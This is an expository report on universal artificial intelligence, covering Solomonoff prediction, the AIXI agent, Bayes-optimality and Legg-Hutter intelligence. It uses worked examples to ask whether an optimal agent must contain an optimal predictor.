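# Must an optimal agent predict optimally? Reinforcement learning on a universal prior

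## The question and the ideas needed to state it

Reinforcement learning is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies how an agent can learn to act well in an unfamiliar environment. After each action the agent receives a number, called the reward, and it must learn by trial and error which actions bring more of it. The theory includes a small family of idealised agents that have unlimited computing power and assume almost nothing about their environment. The best known is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. It chooses its actions using a universal method of prediction that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964.

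The question is whether an agent of this kind that does well everywhere must contain a predictor that does well everywhere. A long-standing argument is that it should, because an agent needs some idea of what each action would lead to in order to choose between them, and so is only as good as its predictions.

The answer depends on what "contain" means. It may mean only that the agent can predict correctly when rewarded for it. It may mean that someone studying the agent's behaviour can recover a world model, which approximates, with bounded error, how the environment responds to each action. Or it may mean that the agent includes a predictor, a component that computes probabilities for what comes next, and that the agent's choice of action depends on those probabilities.

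These questions can have different answers. An agent could choose each action by looking it up in a vast table that lists a good action for every possible course of events, including forecasting games. It can predict when rewarded for it, yet nothing inside it computes a probability. Another agent could have an excellent internal predictor but act in a world where every action earns the same reward. Any behaviour is optimal there, so an observer may learn nothing about that world from watching the agent.

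Practical methods raise the same doubt. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) distinguishes model-based learning, where the agent learns a model of its environment and uses it to plan, from model-free learning, where the agent learns a good policy directly or by estimating future reward. Q-learning, a standard model-free algorithm, never predicts the next observation.

### Agents and environments

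In the general setting, which Leike takes largely from Hutter's work, an agent interacts with its environment in a loop. At step t the agent takes an action aₜ and receives a percept eₜ = (oₜ, rₜ), which consists of an observation oₜ and a reward rₜ. If the agent is a robot, its actions move motors and send data, its observations come from cameras and other sensors, and a human supervisor might supply the reward. The agent is separate from its environment and affects it only through its actions.

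The history h = a₁e₁a₂e₂…aₜ₋₁eₜ₋₁ is the sequence of actions and percepts exchanged by the agent and the environment so far. A policy π gives the probability π(aₜ | h) of each next action after each history, and an environment ν gives the probability ν(eₜ | h aₜ) of each next percept after a history and an action. In the general problem, the next percept may depend on the whole history, whereas much of the literature assumes that it depends only on the last percept and action. The agent may also observe only part of the environment's state, and there may be traps that it can never leave.

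An endless sum of rewards can be infinite, so the agent discounts them. It multiplies the reward at step t by a weight γₜ, and the weights have a finite sum. The usual choice is γₜ = γ^t, with a fixed γ between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, about 99 per cent of the remaining weight falls on the next 459 steps, so the agent has reason to plan roughly that far ahead.

The return from step t is the discounted sum of rewards from that step on, and the value of a policy is its expected return after a given history:

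V(π, ν, h) = E[ γₜrₜ + γₜ₊₁rₜ₊₁ + … | h ] / (γₜ + γₜ₊₁ + …)

The division keeps the value between 0 and 1 when rewards lie in that range. An optimal policy for ν attains the highest possible value after every history, and Leike's assumptions (bounded rewards, finitely many actions and percepts) guarantee that one exists. If the agent knew ν, finding such a policy would be a computational problem, called planning. Because it does not know ν, it needs a way to spread its belief over the environments it might be in.

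### Programs as hypotheses

We can start with a predictor that takes no actions. It only observes a sequence of symbols and predicts the next one. Solomonoff treated every program that could have produced the sequence as a hypothesis and gave shorter programs more weight. In *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) trace this approach to Epicurus's advice to keep every explanation that fits the evidence and Ockham's preference for simple ones.

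Kolmogorov complexity makes "simple" precise. Fix a universal machine U, a computer that can run any program. The complexity of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes U print it:

K(x) = min { length(p) : U(p) = x }

Rathmanner and Hutter compare a string of a thousand 9s with a random thousand-digit number. A one-line loop prints the 9s, while the shortest program for the random number has to write out nearly all of it. The complexity K(ν) of a probability distribution ν is likewise roughly the length of the shortest program that specifies it. No algorithm computes K exactly, but a search can approach it from above by finding shorter and shorter programs.

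Solomonoff's distribution M adds up the programs that account for what the predictor has seen:

M(x) = Σ 2^(−length(p)), over all programs p whose output begins with x

The sum counts each program only up to the last bit that U reads before x is complete. If U's program is an endless run of fair coin flips, M(x) is the probability that the output begins with x. A particular 10-bit program comes up with probability 1 in 1,024, and a particular 20-bit program with probability about 1 in a million, which is why M gives short programs more weight.

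M also includes random sources. *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (Troiani and Murfet, 2026) points out that the sum contains both programs that compute a fixed output and programs it calls samplers, which read their own code and then use the bits that follow as a source of randomness. Up to a constant factor, M therefore equals a weighted average of all hypotheses, including random ones, in which a hypothesis ν has weight 2^(−K(ν)). The predicted probability that a follows x is M(a | x) = M(xa)/M(x). Any program whose output disagrees with x contributes to neither term, so taking the ratio performs Bayesian updating without a separate rule.

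M is a semimeasure rather than a probability distribution: the empty string has probability at most 1, and M(x0) + M(x1) is at most M(x) for any string x. The sum is smaller than M(x) because some programs print x and then halt, or run forever without printing anything more. These programs count towards M(x) but not towards M(x0) or M(x1). In *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*, Hutter corrects for this by rescaling the probabilities of 0 and 1 at every step so that they add up to one.

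The class includes defective hypotheses because no algorithm can list exactly the computable probability distributions. To do so, it would have to determine which programs keep producing output. An algorithm can, however, list the semimeasures that some program approximates from below. Hutter (2006), in *On the Foundations of Universal Sequence Prediction*, credits Leonid Levin with enlarging the class in this way, which lets a program approximate the weighted average too.

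### Dominance and the error bound

No predictor does well on every sequence. Leike repeats a construction due to Shane Legg: at each step, let the next symbol be whichever one the predictor assigns the lower probability. The predictor then errs at least half the time forever, although anyone who knew the rule could predict the sequence perfectly. Predicting well "everywhere" therefore has to mean predicting well on every member of some class, and for M that class is the computable sources. If a predictor is computable, the sequence on which it fails is also computable. M learns every such sequence, so M itself cannot be computable.

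The property behind M's success is dominance. For every computable source μ and every string x,

M(x) ≥ 2^(−K(μ)−c) · μ(x)

where c depends on the machine and not on x. However long the string grows, M assigns it at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the true source does. The reason is short. With probability 2^(−ℓ), random input to U happens to begin with a given ℓ-bit description of μ, and from then on U behaves exactly like μ. Troiani and Murfet apply the same reasoning to statistical models with continuous parameters. They build a single program that imitates a whole Bayesian model, under some conditions on its smoothness, and conclude that M assigns any data at least a constant fraction of the probability that the model does.

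An error bound follows by a calculation that Hutter sets out in his paper on error bounds. Take the logarithm of μ(x)/M(x). By dominance it never exceeds K(μ) ln 2 plus a constant. But the probability of a string is the product of the probabilities of its symbols, each given those before it, so this logarithm is a sum with one term per symbol. The expected size of each term is the relative entropy between the true forecast and M's forecast, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are, and the squared difference between the forecasts is never larger than their relative entropy. Adding up over all time gives the theorem that Solomonoff proved in 1978:

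Σₜ E[ Σₐ ( M(a | x) − μ(a | x) )² ] < K(μ) ln 2 + O(1)

where x stands for the symbols before step t, the inner sum runs over the symbols a that could come next, and O(1) is a constant.

This is Rathmanner and Hutter's convention, which counts the squared error on every possible next symbol. For binary sequences, one can state the same theorem by counting only the error on the probability of a 0. The bound is then half as large, ½ K(μ) ln 2, which is the form in Hutter's earlier paper and in *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity*.

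For a source that takes 1,000 bits to describe, the total squared error over an infinite future is thus at most about 693, plus the constant. An infinite sum of squared errors can only be finite if its terms shrink to zero, so M's forecasts converge to the true ones with probability one. Leike gives an even simpler argument for deterministic sources. Suppose the predictor always guesses the symbol to which M assigns the higher probability. When a guess is wrong, the actual symbol had probability at most one half, so the probability M assigns to the sequence so far falls by at least half. By dominance, that probability never falls below 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is the length of a program for the sequence, so the predictor can be wrong at most ℓ times.

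The bound limits the total error but not when the errors occur. In one respect convergence is very slow, because the probability M assigns to a wrong next symbol falls to zero more slowly than any computable function. One odd consequence, described by Rathmanner and Hutter, is that after a long run of 1s, M assigns a slightly higher probability to a 0 when the run has a simple length, such as 1,000,000, than when it has an unremarkable one, such as 982,093, though both probabilities are tiny.

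A predictor can be judged by its guesses or by its probabilities. Leike considers a coin that gives a 1 with probability 1/3 and a forecaster that always puts that probability at 1/4. The forecaster would guess 0 every time, as would someone who knows the true probability, so it makes no extra mistakes even though its probabilities stay wrong forever. Accurate probabilities are therefore a stronger standard than good guesses, and Leike argues that a general agent needs them because it has to know what its actions will entail. M meets this standard for every computable source. Its probabilities converge to the true ones even for statements about the entire infinite future, such as "no 0 will ever appear".

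### Three hypotheses and four bits

For example, suppose a predictor considers only three hypotheses. A 2-bit program produces fair coin flips, a 3-bit program prints 1s forever, and a 5-bit program repeats the pattern 1110. Their weights are 1/4, 1/8 and 1/32, a ratio of 8 : 4 : 1. The predictor then sees 1, 1, 1, 0. After each bit, it multiplies every hypothesis's weight by the probability that hypothesis gave to the bit, then rescales the weights so they sum to one.

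| Bits seen | Fair coin (2 bits) | All 1s (3 bits) | 1110 repeated (5 bits) | Probability that the next bit is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 8/13 | 4/13 | 1/13 | 9/13 ≈ 0.69 |
| 1 | 4/9 | 4/9 | 1/9 | 7/9 ≈ 0.78 |
| 11 | 2/7 | 4/7 | 1/7 | 6/7 ≈ 0.86 |
| 111 | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/6 | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| 1110 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 5/6 ≈ 0.83 |

The coin starts with the most weight because it has the shortest program, and each bit halves that weight before rescaling. "All 1s" gains weight until the 0 rules it out. The longest program's share of the belief rises from a thirteenth to two thirds.

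The raw weights show dominance. The average of the three hypotheses gives the string 1110 a probability of 1/4 × 1/16 + 1/32 = 3/64. The 5-bit program alone contributes 1/32, or 2/64, so the probability stays at least that high however long the pattern continues. If the repeating pattern is the true source, the predictor guesses wrongly only once, at the fourth bit. Its squared errors on the probability of a 1 add up to about 0.73 over these four bits and about 0.77 over all time. For a 5-bit source, the bound in the one-symbol convention is ½ × 5 × ln 2 ≈ 1.73.

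### From forecasts to decisions

When a decision-maker cannot influence what happens next, results like these come close to vindicating the argument that competence rests on prediction. The best decision need not match the most likely outcome. Rathmanner and Hutter imagine a patient with a 10% chance of cancer, where a missed case carries a loss of 1 and needless treatment a loss of 0.01. Treating has an expected loss of 0.009 and not treating one of 0.1, so treatment is right although cancer is unlikely. The decision requires accurate probabilities, which M supplies. For losses between 0 and 1, Rathmanner and Hutter bound the total expected loss of a decision-maker who relies on a weighted average of hypotheses. The square root of this total exceeds the square root of the total for somebody who knows the true source by at most √(2 ln(1/w)), where w is the initial weight of the true source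 in the average. With Solomonoff's weights, ln(1/w) is again K(μ) ln 2.

### The choice of machine

Every quantity above depends on the machine U, and a different machine would make different programs short. The invariance theorem limits the damage. Any universal machine can run an interpreter for any other, so for machines U and V

K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c

where c is the length of the interpreter and does not depend on x. For prediction, this means that a change of machine alters the error bound only by a constant. An interpreter of 100 bits adds about 69 to the total squared error that the bound allows, once, over all time.

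How much this helps depends on the size of the constant. Hutter considers 100 bits reasonable and perhaps even 2^30, but not 2^500, and concedes that predictions for sequences shorter than the interpreter can be arbitrary. He proposes putting existing scientific knowledge in front of the data, so that the string to be continued is never short. A definition that excluded perverse machines would also help, since for any string, however complicated, some universal machine gives it a complexity of 1. Rathmanner and Hutter propose calling a machine natural if it has a short interpreter on an agreed reference machine, but they admit that nobody has agreed on one and that picking the most natural candidate would be circular. According to Leike, no finite-time guarantee holds across all universal machines, but Solomonoff's method succeeds in the long run even on a terrible one. This long-run success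 does not extend to agents whose own actions determine which data they see.

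## AIXI: reinforcement learning built on the universal prior

In *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence*, Hutter (2000) turned Solomonoff's predictor into an agent called AIXI. He replaced hypotheses about sequences with hypotheses about environments and added a planner that uses the forecasts to choose an action.

### Environments, weights and the mixture

Each hypothesis is a program that reads the agent's actions and writes percepts. Hutter pictures the agent and the environment as two machines that share two tapes. The agent writes its actions on one tape, the environment writes percepts on the other, and each machine also has a private work tape. Each program must be chronological, which means that the percept at step t cannot depend on later actions.

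Environments can also be random. The notation ν(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ) means the probability that environment ν returns the percepts e₁…eₜ when the agent takes the actions a₁…aₜ. This probability is the product of the probabilities of the individual percepts, each given the history before it and the latest action. The double bar separates the percepts from the actions, to which ν assigns no probabilities.

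AIXI's class contains every chronological semimeasure that some program can approximate from below. It covers all computable environments, including those with traps and those that change over time. Leike gives some reason to think it also covers our own world, since current theories of quantum mechanics and general relativity are computable, and a physical system of finite volume and energy can hold only a finite amount of information.

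As in Solomonoff's distribution, each environment has a weight w(ν) = 2^(−K(ν)). The mixture environment is the weighted average:

ξ(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ) = Σ w(ν) · ν(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ), over all ν in the class

Formally, ξ is an environment. Given a history and an action, it assigns a probability to each possible next percept, so an agent can plan in ξ as if ξ were the true environment.

### Updating on percepts, with actions given

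After a history h = a₁e₁…aₜ₋₁eₜ₋₁, Bayes's rule turns the initial weight of an environment into its current weight:

w(ν | h) = w(ν) · ν(e₁…eₜ₋₁ ‖ a₁…aₜ₋₁) / ξ(e₁…eₜ₋₁ ‖ a₁…aₜ₋₁)

An environment gains weight if it gave the percepts a higher probability than the mixture did. Both probabilities take the actions, written after the double bar, as given, so taking an action never changes a weight by itself. Suppose pressing a button earns a reward in one environment and a penalty in another. An agent that presses it gets no evidence about which environment it is in until the next percept arrives.

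Solomonoff's error bound also applies to ξ's forecasts of percepts, with the true environment μ in place of the true source. Hutter calls the actions "pure spectators" in the proof, which is otherwise the same as the one for sequences. But he adds that convergence holds only along the history that actually occurs. Forecasts for actions the agent hasn't tried aren't guaranteed to be accurate, and the agent has to compare those actions with the ones it has tried when it plans.

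### From forecasts to a choice

Suppose that the agent will live for m steps and wants the largest expected sum of rewards. Planning works backwards. At step m, the agent would take the action with the highest expected reward. At step m − 1, it would add to each action's expected reward the best it could then expect from step m, averaged over the percepts that might come first. In general, the best expected total after a history h is

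V*(h) = max over a of Σₑ ξ(e | h a) · ( r + V*(h a e) )

where r is the reward contained in the percept e, and V* is zero once step m has passed. The agent maximises over actions because it controls them, and averages over percepts because it does not. Alternating the two lets each later action depend on the percepts that precede it.

Writing out the whole recursion and inserting the sum over programs gives Hutter's formula for the action at step t:

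aₜ = arg max_aₜ Σ_eₜ max_aₜ₊₁ Σ_eₜ₊₁ … max_aₘ Σ_eₘ (rₜ + … + rₘ) · Σ_q 2^(−length(q))

The formula is easiest to read from the right:

- q runs over the programs that fit both the past and one imagined future. Given the actions a₁…aₘ, such a program outputs exactly the percepts e₁…eₘ. The actions and percepts before step t are the ones that really occurred.
- 2^(−length(q)) is the weight of a program, so this last sum is ξ(e₁…eₘ ‖ a₁…aₘ). As with M, programs that contradict the past drop out of it. Dividing by the probability of the past would turn the sum into a conditional probability, but it would scale every option equally and leave the choice unchanged.
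- rₜ + … + rₘ is the total reward in the imagined future. Another function of the history could stand in its place.
- Each Σ over a percept takes an average, and each max over an action assumes that the agent will act as well as it can at that step.
- arg max picks the action that attains the highest total. If several do, any of them will serve.

The last sum in AIXI's formula is its predictor, which holds all the agent's information about how the world responds. The terms to its left use this information to choose an action. Replacing the last sum with the true environment μ, and leaving the rest unchanged, gives the agent that Hutter calls AIμ, which acts optimally because it knows μ. AIXI is the same planner with a learned forecast, so it contains a predictor by definition. This predictor assigns probabilities only to percepts, not to the agent's own future actions, which the planner chooses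 by maximising expected reward.

### Programs or semimeasures

This report has described ξ both as an average over environments that may be random and as a sum over deterministic programs. The two agree up to a constant factor, as in sequence prediction. Hutter reports that the sum over programs dominates every semimeasure in the class. That includes the average over semimeasures, which is in the class because a program can approximate it from below. The average also dominates the sum, because the sum is in the class and the average gives it a positive weight. Each is therefore at least a fixed fraction of the other.

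A constant factor hardly affects an error bound, but it can change which action the agent chooses, because two mixtures that agree only up to a constant factor may rank two actions differently. Switching from one form of the mixture to the other is therefore much like switching to a different universal machine.

The planner also has two forms. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) has the agent choose a whole policy at once. For each policy consistent with the past, the agent takes every program that fits the history, multiplies the reward the policy would collect from that program by the program's weight, and adds up the results. It then follows the policy with the largest total. Hutter shows that this gives the same actions as alternating maxima and averages.

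### What the designer still has to choose

Hutter describes AIXI as free of adjustable parameters, apart from the horizon and what he considers unimportant details. There are four choices to make.

In 2000 Hutter expected the choice of universal machine to matter only slightly. But *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) points out that AIXI has no known invariance theorem like the one for Kolmogorov complexity. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that some universal weightings prevent AIXI from ever learning to act optimally.

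Hutter suggests using large, simple, finite sets of actions and percepts, such as all strings of length 2^16, and expects the choice to introduce no bias.

Hutter regards the choice of horizon as the only significant arbitrariness. Someone has to choose a fixed lifespan m, and geometric discounting only replaces it with a fixed planning distance. Shane Legg and Hutter object in *Universal Intelligence* (2007) that every fixed horizon is too short for some task. Looking five moves ahead, for example, is enough for tic-tac-toe but not for chess. With weights γₜ = 1/t², the planning distance grows with the agent's age. At step t, about half of the remaining weight falls on the next t steps, and 99 per cent on the next 99t. Hutter finds this appealing because people of age k seldom plan much more than k years ahead. A growing planning distance does not guarantee good behaviour, though. Hutter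 warns that an agent that plans up to step k² at each step k can perform very poorly, because the step at which its plan ends keeps moving. Leike explains that fixed weights avoid this problem because the reward at a given step counts the same whenever the agent considers it.

Leike observes that, for a proper probability distribution, multiplying all rewards by a positive number or adding a constant does not change the optimal policy. With semimeasures the zero point matters, because an environment that stops responding gives zero reward from then on. This is the worst outcome if rewards run from 0 to 1, but the best if they run from −1 to 0. Hutter's formula drops any program that stops before step m from the sum, along with the rewards it had already given, while Leike's definition of value still counts those rewards.

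### Two levers

A small example shows the planner at work. The agent has two levers. Lever L always pays 0.6. Lever R either always pays 0, in an environment with weight 2/3, or always pays 1, in an environment with weight 1/3. (These weights make the arithmetic easy and do not come from program lengths.)

For a single pull, L is better, because it always gives a reward of 0.6, while R has an expected reward of only 1/3. But only R helps the agent learn which environment it is in. L gives the same reward in both environments, so pulling it leaves their weights at 2/3 and 1/3. One pull of R raises one of the weights to 1 and lowers the other to 0.

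With m steps left, pulling L every time earns 0.6m. If the agent tries R first, then with probability 1/3 it receives 1 and stays with R, for a total of m. With probability 2/3 it receives 0 and goes back to L, for a total of 0.6(m − 1). The expected total is m/3 + (2/3) × 0.6(m − 1).

| Steps left | L throughout | R first, then the better lever | Best first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.33 | L |
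| 2 | 1.20 | 1.07 | L |
| 3 | 1.80 | 1.80 | either |
| 4 | 2.40 | 2.53 | R |
| 10 | 6.00 | 6.93 | R |

The agent explores if it has four or more steps left, although the formula doesn't include the bonus for novelty that some learning algorithms add. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) explains that in AIXI an exploratory action has high value only if the information is likely to bring more reward later, and that the agent stops exploring once it is certain enough. It would never pull a third lever that was known to give a reward of 0, even if the lever were colourful.

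The result depends on alternating maxima and averages. If the agent had to fix all four pulls in advance, the best sequence would be L four times, worth 2.40. Trying R is worth 2.53 only because the agent can choose later pulls based on the reward it gets from R.

Under geometric discounting, the trial is worthwhile if γ is greater than 2/3. Legg and Hutter estimate the planning distance as roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps, which is three steps at γ = 2/3, the same threshold as in the table. An agent with γ = 0.5 pulls L forever and correctly predicts a reward of 0.6 each time. If R in fact gives a reward of 1, the agent misses out on 0.4 at every step. Its belief about R stays wrong because it never pulls R.

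In 2000, Hutter thought that most if not all problems of balancing exploration against exploitation would vanish with a long enough horizon, a general enough prior, or both. The lever example supports his claim about the horizon. His claim about the prior is harder to support, because a different prior could make R look so unpromising that no realistic horizon would justify trying it.

### In what sense AIXI is optimal

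*A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) defines AIXI simply as the optimal policy in the mixture environment, which makes it Bayes-optimal. The value of a policy in ξ is the weighted average of its values in the separate environments:

V(π, ξ, h) = Σ w(ν | h) · V(π, ν, h)

No policy has a higher average than the Bayes-optimal one, but an agent that knew the true environment would usually do better. With four steps left, an agent that knew which kind of lever R was would earn 4 or 2.4, an average of 2.93. The Bayes-optimal agent's expected total is 2.53. It is 0.4 lower because the agent doesn't know which kind of lever R is and has a 2/3 chance of wasting a pull that could have earned 0.6.

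AIXI is Bayes-optimal by definition. Hutter compares it to the Bayesian solution of a bandit problem, in which a gambler faces several slot machines with unknown odds. The traditional Bayesian approach starts from a uniform prior over the odds and maximises expected winnings, and the exact solution is widely called optimal. Hutter considers AIXI optimal "by construction" in the same sense. This optimality alone does not establish how much reward the agent will collect in its actual environment.

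Hutter's *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* considers any countable class of environments that contains the true one, and an agent that is Bayes-optimal for a mixture over the class. It proves that if some policy, known or not, is self-optimizing for the class, meaning that its value approaches the best possible value in every environment in the class, then the Bayes-optimal policy is self-optimizing too.

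The proof is short for an agent with a lifespan of m steps. A policy's shortfall in an environment is the difference between the best possible value there and the value the policy achieves, and D is the weighted average of the other policy's shortfalls. The Bayes-optimal policy has the highest average value, so its average shortfall is at most D. Shortfalls are never negative, so its shortfall in the true environment μ, which has weight w(μ), is at most D/w(μ).

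Suppose the other policy in the lever example is to try R once and then use the better lever. It loses 0.6 if R pays 0 and nothing if R pays 1, so D = 2/3 × 0.6 = 0.4. If R really pays 1, the Bayes-optimal agent can lose at most 0.4 ÷ 1/3 = 1.2. With three steps left, it loses exactly that much if it breaks the tie in favour of L, because it earns 1.8 instead of 3. The bound does not depend on m, so the loss per step shrinks to zero as m grows.

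For discounted rewards, the proof uses the current weights instead of the initial ones. The bound would become useless if the weight of the true environment could approach zero, but Hutter shows that with probability one this weight stays above some positive number. The predictor's contribution to the guarantee is that its forecasts never lead the agent to rule out the true environment.

The discounted version also explains why the agent with γ = 0.5 can pull L forever. The theorem requires a policy that would do well even after a history of only L. No such policy exists under geometric discounting, because one trial of R always takes up the same share of the remaining value. If the weights are 1/t² instead, that share shrinks towards zero, the condition holds, and the Bayes-optimal agent pulls L four times and then tries R.

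Hutter verifies the condition for a much larger class, ergodic Markov decision processes. In these environments the next percept depends only on the last percept and action, and some policy keeps returning to every state. A policy can act at random for a while, estimate the probabilities, and then follow the best plan for its estimates. If the lifespan m is a million steps, it might explore for 10,000. Leaving constants aside, exploration reduces the total reward by about 1 per cent, and errors in the estimates reduce it by about as much again. The average shortfall per step falls in proportion to m^(−1/3).

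AIXI's own class, which contains all computable environments, does not meet the condition. Consider two environments that offer an irreversible choice between two doors. In one, the left door leads to a reward of 1 forever and the right door to 0 forever, and in the other the rewards are swapped. Both environments are computable, and no policy can do well in both. Hutter therefore states that no universal agent, including AIXI, can be self-optimizing in general. Lattimore and Hutter (2011) prove in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* that no agent satisfies the strong form of asymptotic optimality, and that whether one can satisfy a weaker form depends on the discounting.

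The positive result covers an agent whose mixture ranges over a suitable class, such as ergodic decision processes. That agent is not AIXI, so *Universal Intelligence* overstates the theorem when it describes it as a proof that AIXI converges to optimal performance wherever a general agent could.

### A score that AIXI maximises

Legg and Hutter begin from an informal idea of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formal measure, now known as Legg-Hutter intelligence, gives every policy a score:

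Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), over all computable environments μ whose rewards never total more than 1

The cap on the total takes the place of a discount, so V(π, μ) is the expected sum of all rewards. The weights favour simple environments, in keeping with Ockham's razor. They depend on how complex an environment is, not on how hard it is to do well there. For example, an intricate world in which every action earns the maximum reward has a low weight even though it is easy to do well in.

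The score rewards sensible action under ignorance, which may not lead to success. Legg and Hutter imagine a questioner who lays out twenty $10 notes and asks of each one, "Yes or No?" A player who says yes receives the note. After a dozen rounds, an intelligent player would say yes every time. Unknown to the player, the questioner will shoot anyone who says yes in the thirteenth round. A less intelligent player who hasn't noticed the pattern might say no and survive. The score averages over many environments, so such luck has little effect on it.

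Chess computers such as IBM's Deep Blue, which played at world-champion level, score badly because they do very well in one fairly complex environment and can do nothing in the rest. A simple program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward would score higher, because it gets some reward in almost every environment. Planning raises the score further. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, an agent at the bottom of a playground slide can rest for a small reward, or climb for no reward and then slide down for a larger one. Over two steps, climbing and sliding yields more than five times as much reward as resting, but an agent that looks only one step ahead will rest.

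AIXI has the highest possible score almost trivially. Since value is a weighted average, Υ(π) is the value of π in a mixture environment with the same kind of weights as ξ. An AIXI built with the same class, weights and reward rule maximises that value by definition. Its top score is therefore no independent evidence that it is a good agent, and anybody who doubts the weights has the same reason to doubt the score. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) takes this position. It endorses the link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Ockham's razor as a basis for the measure.

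The score also depends only on behaviour. Legg and Hutter place no limits on how an agent works inside, so a lookup table of AIXI's actions would score as highly as AIXI. AIXI contains a universal predictor because Hutter specified it that way, but the measure alone does not show that every agent with the top score must contain one.

Genewein and colleagues, who include Legg and Hutter and mostly work at Google DeepMind, use the measure to organise a discussion of AI beyond human level. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as roughly the ability of a median human on most cognitive tasks. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) would outperform large groups of experts at almost everything, for example tens of thousands of experts working on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. AIXI is at the top of the scale, but it is incomputable, so real systems could only approach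 it. They say that they do not use the score literally, and they do not calculate it for any system. They use it to support the idea that intelligence is a continuum, on which AGI and ASI need no sharp thresholds.

They add that AIXI is a learning algorithm, so a fair test would compare it with a language model's architecture and training method, or give it the same training data as the finished model. A specialised system might still outperform it on a particular set of benchmarks. They also acknowledge the objection that average performance over all computable worlds may be the wrong measure for systems meant to be useful in this one. One remedy they mention is to choose a different universal machine, which would give more weight to the environments that matter to people.

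## Prediction games: why a general agent must be able to predict

The Legg-Hutter score averages an agent's performance over many environments, some of which are forecasting tasks. An agent that does well in those tasks has to forecast well, at least when forecasts earn the reward. A top score therefore constrains the agent's behavior, though it does not show that the agent contains a predictor.

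### Guessing bits for reward

*A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, Hutter's 2000 technical report, turns sequence prediction into an environment. A source μ generates bits z₁, z₂, and so on. At step t the agent's action is a guess at zₜ, and its percept is only a reward, which is 1 for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one. The guess and the reward together reveal the bit, so the environment doesn't have to display it. For example, if the agent guesses 0 and receives reward 0, the bit was 1.

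A program that generates a sequence needs only a few more instructions to score guesses about it. So for every computable source, there is a computable environment that scores predictions of its output.

An agent that knows μ should always guess the bit that μ makes more likely, whatever its horizon. Its guesses do not affect later bits, and either guess reveals the same information, so it never has to give up reward now to gain more later. Hutter shows that the agent's expected reward over m steps is m minus the expected number of errors of the best possible predictor.

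No agent can be right from the first step in every such game, since some sequences begin with 0 and others with 1. Lattimore and Hutter proved that no agent can be strongly asymptotically optimal over all computable environments. *AIXIjs* (2017), which accompanies a software demonstration of agents like AIXI, gives a related theorem that no Bayes-optimal policy is asymptotically optimal over a class that contains every computable environment. An argument that starts from an agent "optimal in all computable environments" therefore assumes an ideal that no agent fully attains. But the reduction works one game at a time. An agent with small regret in a particular prediction game predicts well in that game, however it behaves elsewhere.

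### Paying for probabilities

How much a small regret tells us about an agent's predictions depends on the reward. Suppose the agent is rewarded for guessing the next bit correctly, and let p be the true probability that the bit is 1. The best guess is 1 whether p is 0.51 or 0.99, so we can infer from perfect guessing only whether p exceeds one half. Guessing the less likely bit lowers the expected reward by |2p − 1|, which is close to zero when p is close to one half.

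Suppose instead that the agent reports a number q between 0 and 1 and earns one minus the squared error, 1 − (z − q)². Its expected squared error is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The first term comes from the randomness of the source, and the agent cannot reduce it by changing its report. The second is the agent's regret at that step, which is zero only if q = p. If the regret is at most ε, the report must lie within √ε of the true probability. For example, a regret of 0.0025 means an error of at most 0.05. With p = 0.7, the best report earns 0.79 on average and a report of 0.65 earns 0.7875.

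The table compares the two rewards for an agent that holds a mistaken belief about p and acts as well as it can on that belief.

| True p | Agent's belief | Expected loss when guessing | Expected loss when reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.09 |
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.0004 |

In the first row the agent is badly wrong about the probability, but its guesses are as good as anybody's.

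The √ε bound requires low regret at every step. An average regret of 0.0025 over 1,000 steps adds up to 2.5, so ten reports could each be off by 0.5 if all the others are perfect. The general setting also assumes finitely many actions, so the agent has to round its reports, but rounding to the nearest hundredth adds at most 0.000025 to the regret per step.

The regret summed over all steps is the expected total squared error, so by Solomonoff's error bound, an agent that reported M's probabilities would have finite total regret in a game that never ends. Conversely, if an agent has finite total regret in every game with a computable source, its reports converge to the true probabilities in each. Anyone could then use the agent as a universal predictor by presenting the sequence so far to it as a game and reading its next report.

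### What the argument leaves open

This shows that the agent can predict when it is rewarded for doing so, which a lookup table could also do. Even an agent that contains a predictor might not use it in other tasks. For example, it could forecast carefully whenever its rewards follow the pattern of a prediction game, but choose its chess moves by a fixed rule that involves no forecast.

The argument is even weaker for things that no task tests. Suppose the agent observes two sequences but is rewarded only for predicting the first. It can be optimal and know nothing about the second. Another computable environment looks identical for 1,000 steps and then starts to reward forecasts of the second sequence. An agent that does well in both seems to need to be ready for this change, but it can just keep the history and work out the forecasts once they are rewarded, because a finite delay doesn't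 matter under a standard that concerns only the long run.

The reply fails completely for actions the agent never takes. For example, the agent can stay wrong about a lever it has never pulled without any prediction game exposing the mistake. More varied tasks reveal more, because a decision with different stakes shows whether p exceeds some threshold other than one half. The results on recovering a world model build on this idea of testing an agent with many goals.

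### How well AIXI guesses

AIXI contains a universal predictor, so one would expect it to play the guessing game about as well as that predictor does. Hutter expected this too but could prove much less. His bound covers deterministic computable sequences and an agent that looks only one step ahead. If z is the sequence, the number of wrong guesses over all time satisfies

E < 2^(K(z) + O(1))

For the pure predictor, Hutter gives a far stronger bound, which also covers random sources. Let E_M be the expected number of errors of a predictor that guesses whichever bit M makes more likely, and E_μ the number for a predictor that knows the source. Leaving constants aside,

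E_M − E_μ ≤ 2 ln 2 · K(μ) + 2 √(E_μ · ln 2 · K(μ))

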